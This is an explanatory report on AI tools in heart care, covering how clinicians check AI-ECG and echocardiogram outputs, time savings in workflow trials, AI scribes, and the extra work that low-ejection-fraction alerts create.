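# AI in heart care: clinician workload, training and accountability

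## What does keeping a human in the loop mean in heart care?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read heart recordings, identify patients who may have undiagnosed heart disease, and draft reports. They generally keep a "human in the loop", which means that a doctor, nurse or technician verifies, changes or approves an AI output before it affects a patient's care.

Checking the AI's output takes clinicians' time, both at the screen and in the tests and appointments that follow an alert. The check works only if the clinician can notice a wrong answer and do the task without the machine. When it fails and a patient is harmed, the doctor who signed the report usually has to answer for it at present. Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, note that current practice puts final responsibility on the interpreting cardiologist, although most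 legal systems have not settled who is liable when an AI measurement contributes to harm.

The number of AI products is growing quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices with AI that it has authorised for sale in the United States. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) analysed the 4 September 2026 version, which held 1,614 authorisations. The FDA's cardiovascular panel had led the review of 154 of them, 81 since the start of 2023.

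The figure of 154 is rough because it can count some products more than once and leaves others out. Each new version of a product can appear as a separate entry, so the 1,614 authorisations cover about 1,195 distinct devices. Much heart-scan software goes to the radiology panel instead. Sengupta, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for augmenting intelligence in cardiac imaging*, went through the October 2023 list by hand and found 60 cardiac imaging products among the 531 filed under radiology. The list also has gaps because FDA staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. Being on the list does not show that a device helps patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three products, across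 all specialties, with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

### One patient, from ECG to treatment

Suppose a woman of 70 tells her family doctor that she gets out of breath on the stairs. The doctor listens to her chest. With an ordinary stethoscope, the doctor judges the heart sounds by ear. An AI stethoscope records the sounds, and some models also record a short electrical tracing of the heart. Software then checks the recordings for signs of disease.

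The doctor then orders an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A nurse or technician attaches electrodes to the patient's chest and limbs, and the machine records for about ten seconds. The doctor who ordered the ECG often reads it first, and a cardiologist may read it later. ECGs are cheap, and doctors order them readily in family practices, emergency departments and hospital wards, so software attached to the ECG machine is used on many people. Some of that software identifies the heart rhythm, and some estimates whether the heart is pumping weakly, which an ECG does not directly measure.

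If something looks wrong, the doctor refers her for an echocardiogram (echo), an ultrasound of the heart. A sonographer moves the probe, records the images and takes the measurements, of which there can be dozens in a complicated case. A cardiologist interprets the study and signs the report. AI is now used at every stage. It can guide the probe, recognise the view, draw outlines, calculate measurements and draft the report. Heo and colleagues describe a new division of labour in which the sonographer concentrates on getting good images, the software takes measurements in the background, and the cardiologist supervises a longer list of results.

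Her echo might show a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, expels with each beat. A healthy ventricle expels more than half, and the ECG software discussed below counts 40% or lower as low. The echo might instead show aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the left ventricle.

A third possibility is atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating in time. The pulse becomes irregular, and clots can form and cause a stroke. Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG can easily miss it. The doctor may order an ambulatory monitor, a small recorder that the patient wears at home for a day or longer. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so reading the whole recording unaided would be tedious. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software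 as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes a system in which the patient wears a patch on the torso, software searches the recording for abnormal rhythms, and a physician reviews the result.

Treatment depends on the finding. For a low ejection fraction, a cardiologist or the family doctor prescribes drugs. For atrial fibrillation, they weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding before starting a blood thinner. For severe aortic stenosis, cardiologists and surgeons decide whether to replace the valve, and a CT scan helps them plan the procedure. AI can outline and measure the structures on that scan. But as Sengupta and colleagues point out, scans and anatomy vary enough that a reader with advanced training in cardiac CT has to approve the final step.

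The "human" in the loop is several people with quite different training. The cardiologist who signs an echo report has spent years reading echoes, but the family doctor who receives an AI alert on an ECG may be able to judge it only by referring the patient to someone else.

### Rule-based ECG programs and AI-ECG

Computers were reading ECGs long before today's AI. The older programs follow rules that people wrote. They measure the height and spacing of the waves, compare them with set limits and print a phrase such as "normal ECG" at the top of the page.

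Doctors know these programs well and have mixed feelings about them. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. Several trusted the existing program to recognise a normal tracing and to measure standard intervals. They also complained of false alarms, and one had stopped relying on it. None of the 12 had used the newer AI-ECG software in practice, so they could only say what they expected of it.

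AI-ECG learns from examples. To build its low-ejection-fraction algorithm, the company Anumana used the records of 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients who had had an ECG and an echo within two weeks of each other. The developers labeled each ECG according to whether the echo showed an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2023), they used half of the patients for training and a fifth for tuning, and kept the rest for testing. The software found a statistical pattern that separated the two groups, without anyone having to specify what a weak heart looks like on an ECG. A human reader cannot see that pattern reliably, if at all.

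The old and new kinds of software overlap. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI*, a consultancy's market survey, describes deep learning replacing hand-written rules in software that still does the old job of labelling rhythms. For the person checking the output, the technique matters less than what the software is asked to detect. A trained reader can check a label of "atrial fibrillation" by looking at the same tracing, but can't tell from the tracing whether a label of "low ejection fraction" is right.

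### Checking by eye and checking by another test

Checking an ejection fraction measured on an echo is an example of the easier kind of check. The software traces the inner edge of the left ventricle when the chamber is fullest and again when it is emptiest, and estimates a volume from each outline. The ejection fraction is the difference between the two volumes divided by the larger one. With 120 millilitres at the fullest and 50 at the emptiest, it is 70/120, or 58%. The cardiologist can see both outlines on the images. If an outline cuts across the chamber instead of following the wall, the cardiologist redraws it and the ejection fraction changes.

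By contrast, the version of Anumana's ECG algorithm that the FDA (2025) cleared in July 2025 gives one of three results for each ECG: low ejection fraction detected, not detected, or error. It provides no outline for a clinician to inspect. Checking whether "detected" is right means measuring the ejection fraction, normally with an echo, which requires an appointment for the patient and work for a sonographer and a cardiologist.

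US regulation treats cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software as a basis for further testing, not as a source of diagnostic-quality output. *FDA Product Code QXO*, a page on a commercial database, reproduces this definition. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of device news, lists a formal classification order for the category on 10 September 2026. The entry for aortic stenosis software in FDA's *Product Classification* database similarly describes software that suggests the likelihood of the disease "for further referral or diagnostic follow-up".

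How easily a clinician can check an AI's output depends on how the model works, as well as on whether it reads an echo or an ECG. Some newer echo models diagnose conditions such as severe aortic stenosis directly from raw video, without producing any outline or measurement. Heo and colleagues argue that clinicians then cannot verify the output visually. A cardiologist could still measure the valve on the same recording, but that means doing the job again by hand. Other models grade aortic stenosis partly from Doppler traces, the ultrasound record of how fast blood moves through the valve, and these give the cardiologist something familiar to inspect.

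Developers sometimes offer a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, but such a map may not help the doctor judge whether the answer is right. Heo and colleagues do not accept these maps as verification, and evidence from chest X-rays, a different specialty, supports their caution. Sengupta and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a popular method of making the maps did poorly at locating ten kinds of abnormality, especially small ones and those with complicated shapes.

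Some doctors are comfortable using an AI result even if they cannot inspect how it was produced. One of the Stockholm physicians compared AI-ECG to the blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, because doctors act on the troponin result without following every step that produced it. The comparison is fair as long as studies have measured how often AI-ECG is wrong. Relying on AI-ECG in this way also shifts responsibility for checking it from the individual doctor to whoever validated it and whoever makes sure it still works in a particular hospital.

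Two kinds of AI-ECG output escape both checks in ordinary practice. The first is a prediction of a disease that the patient may not yet have, which no test at the time can confirm or rule out. The second is a negative result, which usually prompts no follow-up, whereas a positive result prompts an echo that exposes any error. Under the FDA's instructions for Anumana's algorithm, a negative result should not rule out further examination of a high-risk patient.

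### What a flag is worth

When a second test is the only check, the number of wrong flags determines how much work the checking creates. Anumana's validation study, for example, included 16,000 patients from four US health systems. Each had an ECG, then an echo within 30 days. The algorithm's quality checks rejected 2,040 records, about one in eight, which left 13,960. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the FDA summary and rounded to whole patients.

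| | Ejection fraction 40% or lower | Ejection fraction above 40% | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the AI-ECG | 926 | 2,110 | 3,036 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 10,754 | 10,924 |
| Total | 1,096 | 12,864 | 13,960 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flagged, was 84.5% (926 of 1,096). Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test cleared, was 83.6% (10,754 of 12,864). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who had the disease, was 30.5% (926 of 3,036).

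A doctor who receives a flag needs the last of these numbers, which is by far the lowest. About seven in ten flagged patients had an ejection fraction above 40%. The flag was still informative, because 7.9% of the whole group had a low ejection fraction and a flagged patient was almost four times as likely to have one as the average patient in the group. But a doctor who sent all 3,036 flagged patients for an echo, and no one else, would have ordered 2,110 echoes that did not find the condition and missed 170 unflagged patients who had it.

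Positive predictive value also depends on who takes the test. Everyone in this study had an echo within a month of the ECG, so doctors probably had some reason to suspect heart disease in many of them. If a clinic ran the same software on 10,000 people, 2% of whom had a low ejection fraction, it would correctly flag 169 people and wrongly flag about 1,607, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value would fall below 10%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary with who is tested. Among patients who had already had heart failure or a heart attack, the FDA summary reports higher sensitivity, lower specificity and a positive predictive value above 35%.

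### Four terms for automation

Manufacturers and researchers use words such as "automated" loosely. Heo and colleagues define four terms for echo:

- "AI-assisted" software supports a task that a clinician performs, for example by guiding the probe or suggesting a measurement. In one study that they describe, nurses with no ultrasound experience recorded usable heart images this way after brief training.
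- In an "AI-integrated" workflow, AI forms part of one or more steps: recording, measuring, interpreting or reporting.
- A "fully automated" tool produces a specific output with no manual work, though a clinician may still have to review it.
- In a "human-in-the-loop" workflow, clinicians explicitly verify, modify or approve the AI's outputs before these enter the final report.

A product can be both "fully automated" and "human-in-the-loop", because the first term describes how the software makes its output and the second describes what happens to the output afterwards. The four terms therefore don't form a single scale. For example, an ejection fraction that software calculates without help is fully automated, but there is also a human in the loop if a cardiologist must approve it before signing. The cardiologist may not look closely, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without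 enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

The fourth definition suits an echo laboratory, where a report is held until someone signs it, but it fits an ECG alert less well. Anumana's result can appear in the patient's electronic record within seconds, before any clinician has approved it. A doctor then decides whether to order an echo, and one who decides against it may later have to explain why, because the alert is already in the record.

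## Does AI save time on reading scans and writing reports?

AI saves time on measuring echocardiograms and drafting reports, but the saving in a working hospital can be much smaller than expected from the software's speed. The software takes seconds or minutes. Someone still has to scan the patient, review the results and sign the report, and researchers often leave some of that work out of their timings.

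*Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* (Sun, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with a sonographer with six years' experience on the same 40 echoes at a hospital in Seongnam, South Korea. The AI took a median of 94 seconds per echo, over six minutes less than the sonographer's 490. But the 94 seconds don't include human review, which the results needed. Eight of the patients had moderate aortic regurgitation, a leak of blood back through the valve at the left ventricle's exit. The sonographer graded six of these cases correctly and the AI none, though its grading module was an early version. Both this pilot and the review by Heo and colleagues that cites it list the module's maker, Ontact Health, among their authors' affiliations.

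According to International Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds*, software measured the ejection fraction from heart MRI scans in two or three seconds, while an expert takes about 13 minutes. The software made an error in about 1% of the 27,382 patients, or roughly 270 people. To find those errors, someone has to check the scans the software got right as well, and the researchers want clinicians to keep doing so.

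### A trial in a working echo laboratory

The AI-Echo trial timed sonographers during their normal day. Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at Juntendo University Hospital in Tokyo in early 2024 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers*. Four certified sonographers worked in one of the laboratory's eight booths. Each morning a computer program randomly assigned the booth to work with or without AI that day.

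On AI days the sonographer scanned the patient and sent the images to software called Us2.ai. It returned measurements within about two minutes, with lines on the images showing what it had traced. The sonographer checked these, redid any that looked wrong and measured by hand the few structures the software did not cover. On the other days the sonographer made every measurement by hand. Over 38 days the four sonographers examined 585 patients. All came for screening echoes, for example before an operation, and most had fairly normal hearts.

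Scanning, analysis and reporting together took an average of 13.0 minutes per examination with AI and 14.3 minutes without it, a saving of 9%. Sakamoto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same software cut analysis and reporting time by 70%. The overall saving is smaller because the software shortens the analysis but does not speed up the scan.

The sonographers examined 16.7 patients a day with AI and 14.1 without it, and did not finish early. Multiplying these figures by the average examination times gives about 217 minutes of examinations a day with AI (13.0 × 16.7) and about 202 without it (14.3 × 14.1). This rough estimate suggests that seeing extra patients took up all the time saved and a little more.

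Shorter examinations do not fully explain the increase. At 13.0 minutes per examination, the sonographers would have completed 15.5 examinations in 202 minutes, about one fewer than they did. They may have lost less time between patients. They may also have worked faster because they knew which days were AI days, although the researchers did not tell them what the trial was measuring.

The extra work then reached the cardiologists who finalise the reports. On AI days, they received about 18% more reports from this booth, and each report contained 85 measurements on average instead of 25. By the same rough multiplication, the booth sent them about 1,420 measurements a day instead of about 350. Sakamoto and colleagues did not time the cardiologists, so the trial cannot show whether the hospital spent less staff time per patient.

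The sonographers did benefit in other ways. They rated their mental fatigue at 4.1 on AI days and 4.7 on other days, even though their patient list was longer on AI days. Two cardiologists who did not know which days had used AI rated 41% of the AI-day images as excellent, against 31% of the others. Many AI-day reports also included strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle deforms as it beats, which the sonographers never measured on the other days. Heo and colleagues argue that having more complete reports may be worth more than greater accuracy in any single measurement.

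The trial was limited to one booth in one hospital for about two months, and patients with complicated heart disease might need many more corrections. The software's Japanese distributor supplied part of it free, and two of the distributor's staff were co-authors, although a researcher from outside the study monitored the work. Heo and colleagues describe a second study with similar results, in which AI cut scanning time from 18 to 13.4 minutes and keystrokes from 503 to 231. That study tested 35 healthy volunteers and also had an author affiliated with the vendor.

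### How much time cardiologists save

An older trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), did time the cardiologists. It used 3,495 archived echoes from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. AI traced the left ventricle and estimated the ejection fraction for a random half of them, and a sonographer did this for the rest. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the estimates without being told the source. They guessed it correctly in about a third of cases and were wrong or unsure in the others.

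The cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers' by more than 5%. Some changes could have altered treatment, because doctors consider implanting a defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, when the ejection fraction is 35% or lower. The cardiologist's correction moved the result across that threshold in 1.3% of the AI group and 3.1% of the sonographer group.

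Nearly all the time saved was the sonographers'. They took a median of 119 seconds to trace and estimate an ejection fraction, and zero in the AI group, where the cardiologist was the first person to check the tracing. Cardiologists took a median of 54 seconds to review an AI estimate and 64 seconds to review a sonographer's. Using the trial's mean differences of 131 and 8 seconds, a hospital that handled 1,000 echoes this way would save about 36 hours of sonographers' time and just over 2 hours of cardiologists' time. (A later review by Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, mistakenly gives the 119 seconds as the AI group's time.)

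He and colleagues had no outside funding, and blinding makes their study design one of the stronger ones in this field. But they tested one of the dozens of measurements an echo can involve, at one hospital, and left out 274 echoes whose images were too poor to trace. A cardiologist might have spent longer on those echoes.

A newer trial, AI ECHO INSIGHT, covers the whole draft report. Its registration, Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, lists three ways of interpreting old echoes: by a cardiologist alone, with a sonographer's help, or with AI's help. In results presented in November 2026, cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft and 8.5 minutes to finish a report without AI, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*. This would save a cardiologist who signs 30 reports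 a day almost two hours. Some of the saving may come from having any draft to start from, whether AI or a person wrote it.

The cardiologists still made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, adds that the cardiologists could not tell the two kinds of draft apart. The similar rates are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that the cardiologists did not simply approve the AI drafts without checking them. They do not show that the cardiologists found every error in either kind.

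Much of this evidence comes from one group of connected researchers. *Kaiser Permanente Artificial Intelligence Echocardiogram Interpretation*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, names David Ouyang as the investigator for AI ECHO INSIGHT. Ouyang is also the last author of the 2023 trial and of the study of edited ECG reports described below. Trials by unconnected groups, on patients whose doctors are waiting for the result, would make the estimates of cardiologists' time more reliable.

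### From measuring to verifying

As AI takes over the measuring, the sonographer's and cardiologist's job becomes checking the results. Heo and colleagues describe the old work as procedural and repetitive and the new work as supervisory. Checking is less tedious, but it can also be very quick. In the AI-Echo trial, 85 measurements in a 13-minute examination would leave about nine seconds to check each one if the sonographer did no scanning, so the actual time must have been far shorter.

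In that trial, Sakamoto and colleagues judged more than 90% of the AI's values acceptable without significant change for nearly every type of measurement. The main exception was the width of the left ventricle at its emptiest, where only 70.6% were acceptable. A sonographer who has come to trust the software on the other measurements could easily miss errors in this one.

The number of corrections is also an imperfect guide to the number of errors. He and colleagues compared the cardiologists' final ejection fractions with those the hospital had originally reported for the same echoes. The two differed substantially in 50.1% of the AI group and 54.5% of the sonographer group, yet the cardiologists had substantially changed the estimate on their screen in only 16.8% and 27.2% of cases. Cardiologists often disagree about an ejection fraction when they judge it separately, but they tend to stay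 close to a number they have already seen, which He and colleagues call an anchoring effect. A reviewer may therefore leave an estimate alone without having confirmed it.

There is a much longer record of the changes doctors make to computer-written ECG reports. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the computer's text with the physician's final text for 159,630 ECGs recorded at Cedars-Sinai between 2011 and 2023. The program was GE's Marquette 12SL, which follows hand-written rules like those described earlier. Physicians changed 31.3% of its reports.

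Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change, so that figure is not an error rate. But many of the edits were important. When the program reported an anterior infarct, meaning heart attack damage at the front of the heart, physicians deleted the phrase 44.6% of the time. They also added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports. A prolonged QT interval means the heart is slow to recharge between beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

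The share of reports that physicians edited fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better versions of the program may explain the fall, but the yearly figures are uneven. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Period | ECGs | Reports edited | Read by version 22 | Read by version 23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | under 1% | 0% |
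| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

Physicians edited reports from version 22 less often over time. That version read most of the ECGs from 2015 to 2020, while the overall editing rate more than halved, and other versions can't explain the whole drop. In 2015–16, physicians must have edited at least 41% of version 22 reports, even if they edited every report from the older versions. By 2019–20, they can have edited at most 33%, even if they edited no reports from other versions.

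This could have happened because physicians came to trust the program and checked it less closely, because the patients changed, or because different physicians were reading. Eight physicians read half of the ECGs in the study, so a change in who was reading could move the figures a good deal. Better software may well have contributed too, especially to the low rate in 2023, when nearly all the ECGs went through version 23. A hospital could separate these explanations by asking a second cardiologist to read a sample of unedited ECGs without seeing the computer's text. If the second reader found few errors, the software had probably improved.

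How often physicians made changes also varied with their experience. Those with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%. Newer doctors may defer to the computer more, or they may read simpler ECGs. Either way, the number of edits a hospital counts depends on who reads the ECGs as well as on the software.

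Newer ECG software may leave less to correct. Chiu and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written reports needed fewer major edits than those from the GE program. If so, readers will find errors less often and will have to stay alert for longer between them.

### AI note-writing

Cardiologists also spend much of their day writing up appointments. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, turns it into text and drafts a note for the doctor to check and sign.

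The closest evidence from heart care is a short account of one clinic's experience. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using an AI scribe at the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam. In their first evaluation, cardiologists spent about 30% less time on documentation for each outpatient visit. They could also look at the patient instead of the keyboard. This was not a randomised trial, and Meijer and de Jong give few details of how they measured the time.

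Randomised trials, in other specialties or a mixture of them, have found smaller savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of 238 physicians in 14 specialties, funded partly by the University of California, Los Angeles. Over two months, physicians who had a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than a control group. Those who had Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant saving. Both scribe groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the averages include many notes that physicians wrote without one.

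UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, ran a trial of an ambient AI scribe with 66 doctors and other practitioners. They started using it in three randomly chosen groups of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The practitioners also reported less exhaustion.

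A much larger study, without random assignment, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 started using AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those who used a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer in the electronic record as a whole. The smaller second figure could mean that some work moved to another part of the record, but the margins of error overlap.

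Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports no significant difference between the groups in time spent in the record outside working hours. The only 32% of users who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. Their work may have suited the software best, so a hospital cannot assume that making everyone use it would triple the saving.

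These studies mostly count the minutes that clinicians spend in the record, without separating time spent writing notes from time spent checking them. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, comes closer to separating the two. Documentation took up 11.2% of the appointment with an AI scribe, compared with 36.3% without one. But the appointment as a whole was not significantly shorter once the researchers included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the draft.

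Meijer and de Jong attribute the long checking time to errors in their AI scribe's drafts. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Those mistakes are easy to spot, but another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. The two cardiologists were used to signing junior doctors' notes after skimming them, but they found this unsafe with AI drafts and now recommend reading every line. Each draft takes 15 to 60 seconds to arrive, and the cardiologist must read it before calling in the next patient, so the gap between appointments has grown slightly longer.

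## How much extra work do AI alerts create?

Someone has to read each AI alert, decide whether it applies to the patient and arrange any follow-up. In two large trials of alerts for low ejection fraction, clinicians ordered few or no extra echocardiograms overall. The time spent on reading, phone calls and record-keeping is harder to judge because researchers have rarely measured it.

### One alert, step by step

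The EAGLE trial, which tested alerts for low ejection fraction in Minnesota and Wisconsin, gives a good idea of what the 70-year-old woman's family doctor would have to do if the software flagged her ECG. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, spoke to 29 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had received the trial's alerts.

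In EAGLE, the alert came by email, outside the electronic record, so the clinician had to open the record separately and find the patient. The clinician then reviewed the chart to see whether the patient had known heart disease or a recent echo, and whether another illness, such as cancer, mattered more. Every alert went to the patient's primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG, so some clinicians also had to find out whether a colleague was already dealing with the problem.

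Clinicians then had to contact the patient, who had often already gone home. One clinician said that ordering an echo was easy with the patient in the room, but that otherwise the alert meant an extra half-hour phone call. The call could also be awkward, because the clinician had to tell someone who might feel well that an AI alert had flagged a possible weak heart, without being able to point to anything on the tracing.

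If the patient agreed to an echo, a sonographer recorded it and a cardiologist reported it. The primary care clinician then explained the result and, if the ejection fraction was low, arranged treatment and further tests. Clinicians who decided against an echo had to give a reason, or they kept getting reminders, which came weekly according to the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*.

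Where insurers pay for each service, a hospital can usually charge for the echo and the appointment, but it usually earns nothing extra for reading the alert, checking the chart and recording the decision. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs of EAGLE's approach from the viewpoint of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. They allowed $1,801 for an echo, $2,477 for further tests after a positive one, and $50 for running the AI on each ECG. They listed no cost for the time clinicians spend on alerts. Payment for the software is also unsettled. In *Turning ECG Data into Actionable Insight with AI*, Awasthi (2026), a vice president at Anumana, calls reimbursement "still evolving".

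### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a trial. A health system runs AI-ECG software on 10,000 patients, of whom 3% have a low ejection fraction. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 86%.

- Of the 300 patients with a low ejection fraction, the software flags 258 (300 × 0.86) and misses 42.
- Of the 9,700 patients without one, it wrongly flags 1,358 (9,700 × 0.14).
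- That makes 1,616 alerts, of which 16% are correct (258 ÷ 1,616).
- If every flagged patient has an echo, the system performs about six echoes for each case it finds (1,616 ÷ 258).

The table first varies the share of patients who have the disease, then the alert threshold. The software gives each ECG a score and sends an alert if the score reaches the threshold. With a higher threshold, it sends fewer false alerts but misses more disease. The last two rows assume that the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of the same width.

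| Illustrative case, 10,000 ECGs | True alerts | False alerts | Cases missed | Positive predictive value | Echoes per case found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% have the disease, 86% sensitivity and specificity | 258 | 1,358 | 42 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 1% have the disease | 86 | 1,386 | 14 | 6% | 17.1 |
| 10% have the disease | 860 | 1,260 | 140 | 41% | 2.5 |
| 3%, higher threshold (70% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 210 | 485 | 90 | 30% | 3.3 |
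| 3%, lower threshold (95% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | 285 | 2,910 | 15 | 9% | 11.2 |

The number of false alerts hardly depends on how common the disease is. A clinic with mostly healthy patients would get about as many false alerts as a heart clinic but find a tenth as many cases.

The average is six echoes per case, but the extra cases found by lowering the threshold take many more. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how much work other people will do. Lowering it from the highest setting to the middle one finds 48 more cases and adds 921 echoes, or about 19 for each extra case. Lowering it again finds 27 more cases and adds about 58 echoes for each.

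The calculation assumes that every flagged patient has an echo and that none of them would have had one anyway, but neither was true in the trials.

### Echo use in the two low-ejection-fraction trials

The EAGLE trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 358 clinicians, to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. Over eight months, 22,641 of their adult patients without known heart failure had an ECG during routine care. The software read every ECG but reported only to clinicians in the alert group. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), 2.1% of patients in the alert group received a new diagnosis within 90 days, compared with 1.6% in the usual-care group. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports this as five extra diagnoses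 per 1,000 patients screened. Mayo developed the algorithm, funded the trial and licensed the software to Anumana.

In a second trial, at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. They assigned patients to an alert group or a control group by medical record number. When the software flagged a patient in the alert group, a warning appeared on the doctor's screen. Within 30 days, 1.5% of the alert group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 1.1% of the control group.

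Both trials defined a low ejection fraction as 50% or lower, which includes milder disease than the 40% cut-off in Anumana's current software. The table shows what happened to the flagged patients, with the EAGLE counts taken from Thao and colleagues.

| | EAGLE, alerts | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alerts | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients flagged by the software | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
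| Flagged patients who had an echo | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) | 231 (36.7%) | 248 (42.5%) |
| Flagged patients with a new diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Echo use among all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |

EAGLE's alerts led to about 79 extra echoes. Of the 692 flagged patients, 343 had an echo, compared with about 264 if clinicians had ordered them at the usual-care rate. The extra echoes barely affect the total because the alert group contained 11,573 patients.

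Clinicians in EAGLE did not offset such an increase by ordering fewer echoes for patients whom the software had not flagged. Among these patients, 17.3% had an echo in the alert group and 17.0% in the usual-care group. The overall rise of one percentage point was too small for the trial to distinguish from no change, but it more likely reflects a small increase in testing than a reallocation of the same number of tests.

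For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts added about 11.5 echoes and five diagnoses, or just over two echoes per extra diagnosis. The illustrative example had six echoes per diagnosis. The ratio is lower here partly because the definition of disease was looser and partly because clinicians chose which flagged patients to send for an echo.

In the Taiwanese hospital, targeting seems to have offset the added tests. Doctors in the alert group ordered slightly fewer echoes for flagged patients than doctors providing usual care, but found more cases of low ejection fraction, 79 compared with 50. About 34% of the alert group's echoes found a case, compared with 20% under usual care.

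Tsai and colleagues suggest that cardiologists' involvement explains why echoes found more disease with alerts, even though the total number of echoes stayed the same. Doctors asked a cardiologist to see 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the group without alerts. In both groups, about half of the patients who saw a cardiologist had an echo. Among flagged patients who did not see one, 30.3% had an echo in the alert group, compared with 40.4% in the other group. An alert can therefore lead to an echo for a patient the doctor would have overlooked, while a closer look at another patient can make an echo unnecessary.

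But some of the work had moved to the cardiologists, who saw 184 flagged patients instead of 137. The explanation is also tentative, because Tsai and colleagues examined consultations only after noticing the pattern in echo use. They had planned a trial of 84,000 patients at several centres with a different main outcome, and updated the public registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients joined.

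Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined the echo figures from both trials and estimated a 2% relative increase in echo use, with a plausible range from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. A laboratory with a long waiting list would notice a 9% rise. With a third trial included, they estimated that clinicians must screen 204 patients to find one extra case.

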